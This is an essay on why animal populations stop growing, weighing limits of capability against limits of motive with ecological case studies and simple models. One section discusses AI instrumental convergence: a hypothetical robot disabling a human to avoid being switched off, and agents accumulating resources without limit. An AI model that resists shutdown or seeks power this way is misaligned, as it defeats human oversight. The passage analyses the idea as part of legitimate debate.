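# Why No Animal Species Expands Without Limit: Bounded Capability or Bounded Motive

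## The question, and what would answer it

An animal population grows when its pairs leave, on average, more than two surviving young, and the larger it gets, the more animals each generation adds. If this growth continued, the descendants of a single pair would fill the Earth in a geologically short time. No species has ever done this. One broad explanation is that animals would take more food, space and other resources if they could, but something stops them. The other possibility is that they stop of their own accord once they have enough.

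Charles Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species* that unless living things were destroyed, "the earth would soon be covered by the progeny of a single pair". Darwin chose the elephant as the hardest case, because it was reputed to be the slowest breeder of all animals, and assumed that each pair had six young between the ages of thirty and ninety. Darwin Online sets the different editions side by side. Those up to 1869 give fifteen million elephants alive after five centuries, while the 1872 edition adds a lifespan of a hundred years and gives nearly nineteen million after 740 to 750 years. Both figures are estimates that depend heavily on the ages Darwin assumed. The 1872 version implies growth of only about 2 percent a year, but at that rate a little over six more centuries would put an elephant on every ten square metres of land.

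The explanation from obstacles is the hypothesis of *bounded capability*. Capability is what an agent can obtain with a given amount of effort, time and risk, and an agent is anything that acts towards goals, whether an animal, a person or a machine. The explanation from contentment is the hypothesis of *bounded motive*. Motive is what an agent is disposed to pursue, and how much of it, when it can.

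City pigeons are an example of bounded capability. In *Reducing the availability of food to control feral pigeons*, Senar, Pascual and Peracho (2016) followed a year of public education in Barcelona that aimed to cut the food people gave the birds. People gave less, and pigeon density fell by 40 percent in the two districts with the campaign but did not change in a district without it. In the one district where the researchers looked closely at causes, the loss of food, not culling, explained most of the drop. The pigeons they caught at the end were also in poorer condition, as one would expect if the birds wanted more food than they could find.

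House cats are an example of bounded motive. In *Consistent proportional macronutrient intake selected by adult domestic cats*, Hewson-Hughes, Hewson-Hughes and colleagues (2012) housed eighteen neutered adults individually and gave each about 450 grams of dry food and 380 grams of wet food a day for a week. The cats had to walk only a few steps to reach it. They ate about 1,500 kilojoules a day, less than a fifth of the energy in the bowls. When the researchers repeated the test after 24 days of other feeding arrangements, the cats ate about 1,400 kilojoules a day.

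These two results do not conflict, because they measure different things. The Barcelona figure is a count of pigeons, while the cat figure is how much each cat ate, and these cats could not have bred however much they ate.

### Numbers, area and use per head

Expansion can mean growth in a population's numbers, in the area it occupies, or in the resources each member uses. A simple identity connects them:

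total use = number of individuals × use per head

The area a population occupies affects its total consumption through the number of individuals, which equals area multiplied by density. A population that doubles its range while its density halves consumes no more than before if each animal eats the same amount.

The identity is true by definition and explains nothing by itself, but it shows that limiting each animal's appetite does not limit the population's total use. Suppose every elephant in Darwin's sum eats exactly as much as each of the first two did and never wants more. The nineteen million still eat about nine and a half million times as much as the first pair. These elephants have a *satiable* motive, one that stops driving behaviour once they have obtained enough. Satiable hunger limits how much each elephant eats but not how many elephants there are, so it cannot by itself explain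 why elephants have not covered the Earth. An explanation from motive also needs a claim about breeding, for instance that crowded animals hold back from it.

The reverse combination is possible too. A population of constant size expands in total use if each member uses more every year.

### Genes, individuals and populations

A motive always belongs to an individual animal, which can feel hunger and make choices. A species has no nervous system and can do neither, though people often speak of it as wanting to spread. Population growth is the net result of the members' births, deaths and movements, whether or not any animal aims at it.

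Natural selection acts through inherited differences. If a population stays at a thousand adults and the carriers of one gene variant leave 1 percent more grown offspring than the rest, the variant becomes more common each generation, although the population does not grow. A new variant that adds another 1 percent then displaces the earlier one in the same way. No number of descendants is ever enough, because a variant spreads only if its carriers leave more than their competitors do. In that sense selection favours ever more descendants, and it can do so for a million years in a population that food keeps at the same size.

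Selection has given animals a set of narrower aims, such as food, warmth, a mate or the safety of their young, rather than a wish for descendants. Animals that pursued these aims tended to leave descendants under ancestral conditions. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that people confuse the two because they treat selection and the workings of the brain as one level. Selection involves feedback over generations, which from a distance resembles the pursuit of a goal. Some animals also have brain mechanisms that do pursue goals, by adjusting behaviour until the world matches a state the brain represents. The error is to assume that the goal in the brain must be the "goal" of selection.

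In this view, organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". *Adaptation executors*, a page on the wiki of the online reasoning forum LessWrong, quotes these terms from Tooby and Cosmides and gives human taste as an example. If taste buds worked towards reproductive success in the present, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, but they don't.

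Many biologists write as though animals strove for fitness. Tooby and Cosmides accept this as a shorthand that can help with building models, but they object to taking it literally. The distinction matters greatly for the question of expansion, because an animal that literally maximised its descendants could never have enough of them, whereas a hungry animal can eat until it is full.

An animal that wanted descendants as such would have to know that mating produces them. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth argues in Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come from* that only humans know this. She acknowledges that no literature tests the question directly, so the argument relies on evidence about related abilities. Chimpanzees that have learned to sort objects by the effort of lifting them do no better than chance when they have to sort without lifting first, which suggests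 that they do not reason about weight as a hidden cause. Researchers have observed apes planning only hours or a few days ahead, while an ape's pregnancy lasts nearly as long as a human one. Failing to find an ability does not prove that it is missing. But the sexual and parental behaviour of animals does not seem to require knowing where young come from, because appetites for mating and for tending the young already in front of them would produce the same behaviour.

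### Ends and means

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to obtain something else. A hungry cat that scratches at a door wants the food behind it more or less for its own sake, and wants the door open only to reach the food. Hunger evolved because well-fed cats left more kittens, but the cat is not seeking food in order to have kittens.

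This distinction is a problem for the hypothesis of bounded motive, because an agent with modest final goals might still want a great deal as means to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *instrumental convergence* for the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) considers the extreme case of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if using resources doesn't take away from anything else it values and no other action looks better to it.

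Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the thesis conflates several claims. Even if resources are useful for a wide range of goals, agents won't necessarily pursue them, because agents have more than one goal at a time. Someone with plenty of uses for money may still decline to rob a bank. And even if agents do pursue resources, it remains open how much they will pursue. All animals pursue resources, so for them the question is nearly always how much they would pursue if resources became easy to get.

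The question about animals came up in debates about AI through the instrumental convergence thesis. In a 2019 exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would disable a human who might switch it off. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and cited the orangutan as a non-social animal that does not seek to dominate.

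### Why watching animals as they are does not settle it

A small model shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent takes an amount R of some resource at a total cost of R/g, where g is the agent's capability. Each unit costs 1 at g = 1 and 0.1 at g = 10. The agent chooses the R that maximizes benefit minus cost, so it keeps taking more until the next small amount would bring only as much benefit as it costs.

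Ecologists use the same stopping rule for real animals. Brown (1988) argued in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition* that an optimal forager should leave a patch of food when its harvest rate just balances the energy it burns, the danger from predators and the value of whatever else it could be doing. Brown set out trays of 3 grams of millet mixed into 3 litres of sifted soil for four species of seed-eating rodents in Arizona, and measured the seed left after a night or a day. The amount left differed consistently between species, and between trays under bushes and trays in the open. A rodent may leave a tray while still hungry and able to find more seed, because the next seed is not worth the digging and the danger.

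Now take three agents with different motives.

Agent A values each unit at 2 until it has 2.3 units, and places no value on any more. Each unit costs 1/g, which is less than 2 when g is above one half. At every such g, Agent A therefore takes 2.3 units and stops, because further units would add cost without benefit.

Agent B gets a benefit of 10(1 − e^(−R)), which rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 10. The slope of that curve, 10e^(−R), is the extra benefit per unit of R. Agent B stops where the slope equals the cost of a unit, 1/g. Solving 10e^(−R) = 1/g gives R = ln(10g).

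Agent C gets a benefit of 3√R, which keeps rising with R, but ever more slowly. Its slope is 1.5/√R. Agent C stops where 1.5/√R = 1/g, so R = (1.5g)².

| Capability (g) | Cost of a unit | Agent A takes | Agent B takes | Agent C takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 225 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 22,500 |

The model is only an illustration. Its constants were chosen to make the three agents coincide at g = 1 and are not based on measurements of any animal. It covers only use per head, for a lone agent with no young or rivals, drawing on a resource that never runs out.

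At g = 1, all three agents take about 2.3 units and stop. An observer couldn't tell from this behavior alone whether they want no more or can't take more. Agent A wants no more, but Agent C would take ten thousand times as much if its capability rose a hundredfold.

Agent B is harder to classify. Its benefit can never exceed 10, and with 2.3 units it already has 9 of the 10, so it seems fair to call its motive bounded. But it still takes 2.3 units more for each tenfold rise in capability. To take ten times its original amount, it would need a billionfold rise, while Agent C would need roughly a threefold one. At any single moment, the question "capability or motive?" has no clear answer for either agent, because each stops where the falling benefit of another unit meets its cost, and a change in either would move that point. The question of how the amount taken responds when the cost falls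 does have a clear answer.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about advanced AI. If resources keep getting easier to acquire, expansion can remain worthwhile even when returns decline steeply, whereas an agent without easy ways to acquire more may find that doing so isn't worth the effort. Restraint in an agent of limited capability is therefore weak evidence about what it wants.

### Raising capability while motives stay the same

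The formal study of this problem, inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In one fixed environment, infinitely many sets of rewards can fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if an experimenter can change the environment at will while the agent's rewards stay the same, much as a psychologist might move one mouse through a series of mazes, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the rewards as fully as theory allows. What remains unknown is mostly harmless, such as the units of reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if an agent chooses with some randomness and has the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, its behaviour there reveals those rewards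 up to an added constant.

Both results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its wants into action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption, which makes the problem worse. Behaviour then depends on two unknowns, the agent's rewards and its way of planning, and any behaviour can be reconciled with any rewards by some way of planning. If a cat leaves its food, it may want no more and be acting sensibly, it may want nothing at all and be following a fixed routine, or it may crave the food and consistently act against its own wants. Watching the cat in more environments does not rule out the last two explanations, and neither does a preference for simple explanations, since the last is about as simple as the first.

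Hardly anyone would believe in the perverse cat, because we assume that selection has left animals fairly good at weighing gains against losses. That assumption comes from outside the record of behaviour, though Brown's rodents give it some support. It is safest in the surroundings where the animal's ancestors lived. Tooby and Cosmides hold that present behaviour is adaptive only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones. A large jump in capability is likely to take an animal well outside those past conditions, so behaviour is hardest to interpret in the test that would reveal most about motive.

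Even so, the informative cases are those in which capability rises while motives stay the same. The Barcelona campaign reduced capability. It showed that food affected the number of pigeons, but not how many there would be, or how much each would eat, if food became ten times easier to get. The cats came closer to the right test because they could get food with almost no effort, and on that evidence they look more like Agent A or Agent B than like Agent C. But the evidence covers only how much each cat ate, and the cats could not breed.

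Two cases approximate the experiment for whole populations. In one, people carry a species to a place without its old enemies. In the other, human tools have improved much faster than evolution could change human appetites. The human case is the less clean test, because culture can change people's desires about as quickly as tools change what they can get.

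## How food, predators and crowding stop population growth

The simplest model of growth assumes that an animal's chances of breeding and dying do not depend on how many others there are. Let N be the number of animals, t the time in years, and r the yearly births per animal minus the yearly deaths per animal. Then

dN/dt = rN

where dN/dt is the speed at which the population grows. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), with N₀ the starting number and e about 2.718. This is *exponential growth*, and Darwin's elephants are an example with a small r.

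Now suppose that each additional animal lowers the growth rate per head by a small fixed amount a, because births fall, deaths rise, or both. Growth per head becomes r − aN, which reaches zero when N = r/a. Writing K for that number gives the *logistic equation*, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate per head in an almost empty environment, and K is the *carrying capacity*, the population size at which births and deaths balance in a given environment. Growth per head is nine tenths of r at a tenth of K, half of r at half of K, and zero at K. Above K the population shrinks. Ecologists use the term *density dependence* when birth, death or movement rates change with crowding. Food, predators, disease and weather are *extrinsic limits*, which come from outside the population, but animals can also slow their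 own population's growth, for instance by defending territories.

K depends on the animals' abilities as well as on the land. Riotte-Lambert, Benhamou and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial memory shapes density dependence in population dynamics*, simulated foragers in a square with 400 patches of food that regrew after each visit. An animal that ran out of energy died, and one that stored enough produced an offspring. In some populations the animals searched more or less at random, while in others they remembered where the good patches were and went back to them. The populations with memory also stopped growing, but at a level 45 percent higher and with 78 percent less food standing in their patches.

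### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard landed 29 yearling reindeer, 24 of them female, on St Matthew, a 332-square-kilometre island in the Bering Sea. The reindeer were emergency food for nineteen men at a navigation station. The men soon left without shooting any, and the island had no predator that could kill an adult reindeer.

The biologist David Klein visited in 1957 and estimated the herd at 1,350. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) reported that the animals were in excellent condition that summer. Klein counted 6,000 in 1963. On the next visit, in 1966, there were 42, and the only male probably could not breed. The herd later died out.

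From 1944 to 1963 the herd grew by an average of about 32 percent a year (r = 0.28), doubling every two and a half years. Another century at that rate would have produced about 9 × 10^15 reindeer, or about sixty on every square metre of land on Earth.

Researchers agree that the reindeer starved, almost certainly in the winter of 1963–64, but disagree about why they could not get food. Klein concluded in 1968 that the food supply, interacting with the climate, had regulated the herd. The reindeer had eaten nearly all the lichen, their preferred winter food, and average adult weights had fallen by about two fifths since 1957. Klein also reported that the number of calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963. Snow was extreme the following winter.

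Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, blame the crash on weather alone. They trace the figure of 75 calves per 100 cows to a small sample that Klein had earlier rejected as biased. The full estimate for 1957 is 60 calves per 100 cows, the same as in 1963. Growth seems to slow from 34 percent a year before 1957 to 28 percent afterwards, but the faster early growth could be explained by the founders being mostly female. If every female calved and no animal died in the first two years, the herd would have numbered 89 by 1946, and steady growth of 28 percent a year from then on would account for both later counts. Under logistic growth with a carrying capacity of 7,000, by contrast, a herd of 6,000 would have been growing at only a seventh of its maximum rate.

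They also point to crashes in sparse populations. Caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian High Arctic fell by 83 percent in the winter of 1996–97, from a density about six hundred times lower than that on St Matthew. Food was still there, but snow and ice kept the caribou from reaching it. On St Paul Island, also in the Bering Sea, an introduced reindeer herd took twelve years to dwindle almost to nothing, which is closer to what one would expect if food ran out gradually.

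Klein later reconstructed the fatal winter with two climatologists. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports their conclusion that record snow and hard crusts cut the reindeer off from already depleted food. Klein had found fetal bones within their mothers' skeletons, which suggests that most of the pregnant females died around the time of the great storms of February and March 1964.

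The speed of the crash makes weather the more likely trigger. But Miller and colleagues also argue that the herd would have crashed even with its lichen intact, and we can't establish that from one island without a comparison herd. About one caribou in six survived the worst of the low-density crashes they describe, while fewer than one reindeer in a hundred survived on St Matthew. The missing lichen may have made a terrible winter worse, although the caribou also had the advantage of being able to walk to other islands over the sea ice.

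Both explanations are about capability. The reindeer were still calving at the same rate in their last summer, when they had already stripped the island of its best winter food.

### Limitation, regulation and delay

Part of this disagreement arises because a factor can stop growth in two senses. A *limiting* factor is anything that lowers a population's growth rate or the numbers it reaches. A *regulating* factor affects each animal more strongly as numbers rise, so it pushes a large population down and lets a small one recover. A winter that kills 30% of a reindeer herd, whatever the herd's density, limits the herd but does not regulate it.

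The logistic equation shows how density-dependent limits combine with bad weather. If weather kills the same fraction m of the population each year at every density, growth per head is r(1 − N/K) − m, which is zero when N = K(1 − m/r). With r at 0.3 and m at 0.1, the population settles at two thirds of K. The weather lowers the level at which the population settles, but it settles only because of the term N/K. Without that term, the population would grow at 0.2 a year forever, or die out if m were larger than r. It would hold steady only if m happened to stay exactly equal to r, so something other than weather has to explain why animal populations neither vanish nor fill the Earth.

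The song sparrow population on Mandarte Island, British Columbia, grew for three or four years and then collapsed in a single year, three times in a quarter of a century (Krebs 2002, *Two complementary paradigms for analysing population dynamics*). At high density the sparrows raised fewer young, and adding food to their territories reduced this effect. Food shortage therefore slowed population growth by reducing breeding but, on the available evidence, never stopped it. Heavy winter losses caused the largest changes in numbers.

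Even a strong regulating factor can fail to keep a population steady if it acts late. Suppose the brake depends on the number of animals τ years ago:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N(t − τ)/K)

With the reindeer's r of 0.28 and a delay of five years, growth per head when the herd reaches K still depends on the herd's size five years earlier, which was about a quarter of K. Growth per head is still around three quarters of its maximum, so the herd overshoots. The same delay later keeps numbers falling after they have dropped below K. In this equation the swings die away if r × τ is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and continue indefinitely if it is more. For the reindeer, that threshold is a delay of about 5.6 years.

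Lichen can delay a food shortage for years, because a herd can live on growth that took decades to accumulate. Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, found that 41 years after the die-off, the lichen on St Matthew weighed only 12 percent as much as in similar plant communities on neighbouring Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached. A warmer and drier climate had also slowed the recovery.

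Predators overshoot too. Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes two pairs of wolves released in 1960 on an island full of deer. Within four years there were thirteen wolves and far fewer deer, and by 1968 one wolf was left.

### Feeding hares and fencing out their enemies

To test whether a particular factor limits a population, researchers can remove that factor and see whether the population grows. The best-known attempt involved snowshoe hares, whose numbers in the forests of Canada and Alaska rise and crash about every ten years.

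Extra food did not stop snowshoe hare populations from crashing at Kluane Lake in the Yukon, although winter hunger had seemed the obvious cause. *Using experimentation to understand the 10-year snowshoe hare cycle* (Krebs, Boonstra and Boutin, 2018) reviews forty years of work there. In the first trials, from 1977, the team put out commercial rabbit chow. Hare density rose, but the fed populations still crashed. Critics objected that chow was unnaturally rich, so the team felled large spruce and aspen trees, whose twigs hares eat readily. That did not slow the decline either.

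Krebs, Boutin and colleagues (1995) tested the effects of food and predators, separately and together, for eight years on areas of one square kilometre in *Impact of Food and Predation on the Snowshoe Hare Cycle*. Some areas received extra food all year, one had an electric fence that kept out lynx, coyotes and other ground predators, and one had both. During the peak and decline of the cycle, the fence alone doubled the density of hares, food alone tripled it, and the two together raised it elevenfold. The team also fertilised two blocks of forest, which made the plants grow faster but did not increase the number of hares.

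Ker reports in *Arctic stakeout yields hare-raising results* that the combined treatment delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Owls and other birds of prey caused about 40 percent of the predation, and the team's attempts to keep them out with nets and fishing line failed. Hares could also pass through the fence, and predators killed many of them outside. Among the radio-collared hares that died between 1989 and 1993, predators killed 83 percent and 9 percent starved.

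Two weaknesses in the design limit what we can conclude from the elevenfold figure. The team had only one area for each fenced treatment, so something unusual and unnoticed about the site may have contributed. The fed areas also filled mainly with hares from elsewhere, so although numbers rose on one square kilometre, it does not follow that feeding the whole Yukon would have tripled its hares.

If the fence and the food had acted independently, the expected rise would have been roughly sixfold (two times three). A later winter experiment, in which researchers fed individual hares and followed them, suggests why the combined effect was larger. Predators were still the immediate cause of death, but the fed hares survived the winter about twice as well as the others. They spent less time foraging and more time in conifer cover, which probably made them harder to catch. Food shortage had been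 increasing deaths by exposing hares to lynx while they foraged.

When food was easy to get, each hare spent less time looking for it, as an animal with a satiable motive would, but the number of hares on fed land rose.

Hares also begin to bear fewer young about two years before the population peaks. Krebs and colleagues attribute this to chronic stress from predators rather than restraint in response to crowding, because they found that breeding females had the highest levels of stress hormones in the summers with most predators, and that stressed females produced fewer young. Stressed mothers also had stressed offspring, which might explain why numbers stay low for several years after a crash, although that evidence comes from only eight litters. In the newest analysis, *Demographic mechanisms of snowshoe hare population cycles in Yukon, Canada*, Oli, Kenney and colleagues (2026) used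 more than 20,000 captures of over 7,000 hares between 1977 and 2020. They found that declines come mainly from poorer survival, especially of young before weaning, and less from reduced breeding. The cause of the changes in breeding is still unsettled.

### What happens after one limit goes

Other wild animals responded to extra food much as the hares did. In 1990, Stan Boutin, a member of the Yukon team, reviewed 138 cases in which wild land vertebrates were fed and found that density typically rose two- to threefold. Prevedello, Dickman and colleagues later analyzed 148 experiments on small mammals in *Population responses of small mammals to food supply and predators* (2013) and found a smaller average rise of 1.5-fold. The rise was larger where predation was reduced and where animals could move in from outside. Most of it came from immigration and a little from extra breeding, and they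 found no effect on survival.

These averages show that food commonly limits how many animals live in a place. They don't reliably predict how much a whole species' population would grow if food increased everywhere, because there would be no hungrier neighbours to move in. Over a longer period, extra births might matter more than they did in these experiments.

*Insights From Observations and Large‐Scale Field Experiments on Vole Population Cycles* (Korpimäki, Banks and Klemola, 2025) reviews four decades of research in western Finland, where vole numbers rise and fall in cycles of about three years. The team built four one-hectare enclosures with fences that stopped other voles from moving in and netting over the top, so that neither weasels nor birds could get in. By late summer 1997, the voles inside had reached more than twenty times the density of those outside. The proportion of females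 breeding stayed high that summer, but the population crashed almost to zero the following winter. The voles had clipped about 90 percent of the green shoots on plots open to them and killed willows by gnawing.

The next experiment added winter food. Inside the fences, the food prevented the crash in the second winter. Outside, where predators could still reach the voles, it had no obvious effect. Even the fed and fenced populations did not grow without limit, because their growth slowed as density rose in the first winter.

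The voles fit a simple model in which one factor limits growth at a time. Predators kept their numbers low, so food made little difference until the predators were gone, and then winter food became the limit. Hares fit this model less well, because either treatment alone raised their density. Food and predators limited their growth together, and each worsened the other's effect. In both species, numbers rose when the animals' capability rose and stopped rising when they met another obstacle.

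Predators can also turn a halt in population growth into a steep decline. In the Finnish study area, least weasel numbers followed vole numbers with a lag of nine to twelve months, so there were still many weasels when the voles had begun to decline. Reducing only the weasels in unfenced areas did not prevent the voles' summer decline in 1992. In 1995 the researchers also reduced stoats and birds of prey, and vole numbers did not decline in those areas, though they did elsewhere. Korpimäki and colleagues conclude that winter food shortage may stop the voles' growth in numbers, which gives predators time to catch up and drive the population down.

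### Why counts alone often fail to show density dependence

Ecologists have run experiments like these on few populations. For most, they have only yearly counts, and they look for density dependence by plotting the growth rate against the number of animals. If crowding slows growth, the points should slope downwards.

Food, predators and crowding often do not stop population growth. Krebs cites a review of great tits in Europe in which clutches were significantly smaller at high density in only 12 of 24 long-term studies. In the Columbia River, the relation between the number of adult salmon and the number of their young differed before and after 1946. Among the elk of northern Yellowstone, herd size accounted for only about 12 percent of the year-to-year variation in growth.

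Weather can hide the effect of crowding on population growth. When researchers looked at the elk herd's calves in winter instead of the whole herd, losses were clearly higher at high density, and density and winter severity together explained 73 percent of the variation. Delays can also hide the effect, because this year's growth may depend on crowding several years ago. A tightly regulated population also varies little in size, so when its growth is plotted against density, the points bunch together and show no slope.

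The opposite error is also possible, because counting mistakes alone can produce a downward slope. Population size appears on both axes, since the growth rate is next year's count divided by this year's. If observers overcount a herd one year, it will seem to shrink the next, and if they undercount it, it will seem to grow.

Krebs argues that if theory guarantees that growth must fall with density, a plot that shows no such decline cannot count against the theory, and there is no rival hypothesis to test. Riotte-Lambert and colleagues regard density dependence as repeatedly demonstrated in wild populations. These views are partly compatible, because some density dependence can be common even if its exact form varies between places and years. That variation makes it useless for prediction in the cases Krebs describes.

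Disturbing a population shows what limits its growth more clearly than watching it does. In Florida, researchers removed every colony of a territorial form of fire ant from six circles, each with a radius of 18 metres. After one year the ants had made up 60 percent of the difference between these circles and untouched plots, and after two years they had made up all of it. Neighbouring colonies spread into the cleared circles, new queens founded more colonies, and growth stopped at about the previous level.

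### Trade-offs and the Darwinian demon

Animals also face limits inside their own bodies. In 1979, the ecologist Richard Law used the name *Darwinian demon* for an imaginary organism without these limits. It would start breeding at birth, produce unlimited young and never die.

A female snowshoe hare can bear about sixteen young in a good summer, and those young breed the next year. Hares live about a year on average. If none ever died, each pair would become nine pairs within a year, and two hares would become about seven billion in ten years.

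No demon exists because survival and breeding draw on the same limited supplies of energy and time. Let x be the share of its energy that an animal puts into breeding, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the animal adds 1.2x surviving young to the population each year and has a chance of 1 − x² of living to the next. For each animal this year there will then be, on average,

1 + 1.2x − x²

animals next year. The total is highest at x = 0.6, where it is 1.36. An animal that puts everything into breeding dies and leaves 1.2, and one that never breeds leaves only itself. A demon would have the 1.2 young and certain survival as well, a total of 2.2. The numbers are invented, but they show why selection for the most descendants does not favour the largest possible litter every year. An animal at x = 0.6 has fewer young this season than it could, and this is not restraint, since breeding harder would leave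 it with fewer descendants.

These trade-offs determine how fast a population can grow, but slow growth alone does not limit its final size, as Darwin's elephants show. Trade-offs help limit that size by leaving every species vulnerable in some way to crowding or enemies. When food runs short, an animal has less energy to divide between breeding and survival, so one or both must suffer. A hare that hides from predators is safer but eats less.

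Voles breed about as fast as any mammal, with five or six young in a typical litter and several generations a year. During the population decline in Finland, predators killed about 9 percent of the voles every day. Korpimäki and colleagues report that each surviving female would have had to produce eleven young every three weeks to make up for these losses, a rate no one has ever observed in a vole population.

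## Whether animals hold back their own numbers

Food shortage and predators stopped the hare and vole populations from growing, but they don't seem to explain every halt in growth. Red grouse on British moors eat only a small part of the food around them, yet their populations repeatedly stop growing and decline. In 1962 the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that many animals limit their own numbers before food runs short. The bounded-motive hypothesis depends on a similar claim, that animals limit their own breeding.

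### Breeding for the good of the group

Wynne-Edwards argued that if all animals bred as fast as they could, they would strip their food supply and starve. In his account, they avoid this by displaying to one another, which reveals how dense the population is, and fewer animals breed when it is dense. He thought much of social life served the same function. Territories limit the number of breeding pairs on a piece of land, and dominance hierarchies help determine which animals breed. He explained communal breeding and *leks*, the grounds where males gather to display to females, in a similar way. In 1964 he presented the idea to general readers in a Scientific American article, *Population Control in Animals*.

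An animal shows *reproductive restraint* if it breeds less than would maximise the number of its own offspring that survive. Selection among individuals should remove this trait, since animals that hold back leave fewer surviving young than animals that don't. Wynne-Edwards recognised this difficulty and explained restraint by *group selection*, in which populations that overuse their food die out and populations whose members hold back replace them.

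A worked example shows how much group selection would have to overcome. Suppose that 10,000 birds live on a moor that could feed 20,000. They judge the crowding from one another's displays and limit their breeding, so that each leaves one grown offspring on average and the population stays the same size. Then a mutant appears that ignores the displays and leaves 1.1 grown offspring, as do all its descendants. After t generations there are 1.1^t birds of the new type, so after 97 generations there are about 10,000 and the moor is full. Hunger then kills birds of both types, but the new type still leaves 10 percent more young than the old one, and after another fifty generations it outnumbers the old type by about 120 to one. The food that the restrained birds saved has gone only to the mutant's descendants. In practice the restrained birds would do even worse, because they would breed less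 as the moor became more crowded.

If fast-breeding birds take over a moor, ruin it and starve, restrained birds from elsewhere could recolonise it. But a single fast-breeding immigrant can start the same takeover in any restrained population, so group selection can preserve restraint only if it works faster than migration and individual selection together.

In *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), the biologist John Maynard Smith accepted that restraint of this sort would have to evolve by group selection and asked how likely that was. In an interview recorded in 1997, Web of Stories' *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*, he recalled finding that selection between groups can work, but only if the members of each group are genetically very alike and the groups differ from one another. In his model, this required a single pregnant female to found each group. Few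 animal populations start that way and then stay closed to outsiders.

Maynard Smith also distinguished group selection from William Hamilton's idea that a gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. He was the first to call Hamilton's idea *kin selection* in print, so that people would stop confusing the two.

The American biologist George Williams made a more general objection in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). A trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that reason, and Williams argued that biologists should explain a trait by selection between groups only when selection between individuals cannot explain it. A bird that defends a territory secures food and a nest site for its own young. The territory also leaves less room for other pairs, but that is not evidence that territorial behavior evolved to limit numbers.

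### Why a small clutch can leave more young

Many birds lay fewer eggs than they physically can. The ornithologist David Lack argued in 1947 that selection favours the clutch that yields the most surviving young, so laying fewer eggs is not restraint. In his view, parents can bring only so much food to the nest, so each chick in a larger brood gets less. Ricklefs (2000), in *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*, traces the dispute that followed.

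Suppose, purely for illustration, that each chick in a clutch of c eggs survives with probability 0.8 − 0.08c. The expected number of survivors is then

0.8c − 0.08c²

A clutch of four eggs yields 1.92 survivors, five yields 2.00, six yields 1.92 and eight yields 1.28. A bird that could lay eight eggs but lays five is not holding back, because any other clutch size would leave it with fewer surviving young.

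Alexander Skutch, who had spent years watching tropical birds, disagreed. He thought these birds lay small clutches because the adults live long and few young are needed to replace them. He also argued that a mutation for higher fecundity would not help any individual bird find food or escape its enemies. That is true, but the bird's offspring would inherit the mutation and become a larger share of the population. Lack also pointed to grey herons, whose numbers recovered quickly after a severe winter. They could not have recovered so quickly if they laid only enough eggs to replace normal deaths.

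Skutch had a better argument in his field notes. Parents did not normally search for food all day, and they brought more when the chicks demanded more, so they seemed to have capacity to spare. Reginald Moreau, another ornithologist, had already suggested in 1944 why they might not use it. Feeding five chicks instead of four could wear the parents out and shorten their breeding lives, so they would raise fewer young in total.

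Predators could also favour small broods. Skutch suggested that parents with few chicks visit the nest less often and so are less likely to reveal it to enemies. Lack accepted the logic and saw no conflict with his own theory, because any danger that rises with brood size would favour a smaller clutch. He proposed testing the idea by comparing the nesting success of broods of different sizes. Ricklefs describes how biologists in the 1960s replaced Lack's theory with a broader one about dividing time and resources over a lifetime. None of these explanations supports Wynne-Edwards, since in each of them the smaller brood still leaves the parent the most descendants.

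### When overuse harms an animal's own descendants

In the moor example, all the birds ate from one supply, so the mutant's family got the whole benefit of breeding faster but shared the resulting food shortage with every other bird. The outcome can change if animals live and breed where they were born, because then a family that overuses its food mostly starves itself.

*The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication* (Werfel and Bar-Yam, 2004) simulates predators and prey on a grid, and NECSI's *Spatial predator-prey models and the evolution of altruism* describes how the simulation runs. Each cell is empty, holds prey, or holds both prey and predators. At each step, prey may spread into empty neighbouring cells, and predators may spread into neighbouring cells that hold prey. Predators may also wipe out the prey in their own cell and then die themselves. Their offspring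 breed slightly faster or slower than they do. Predators that breed very fast spread at first, then use up all the prey within reach and die out.

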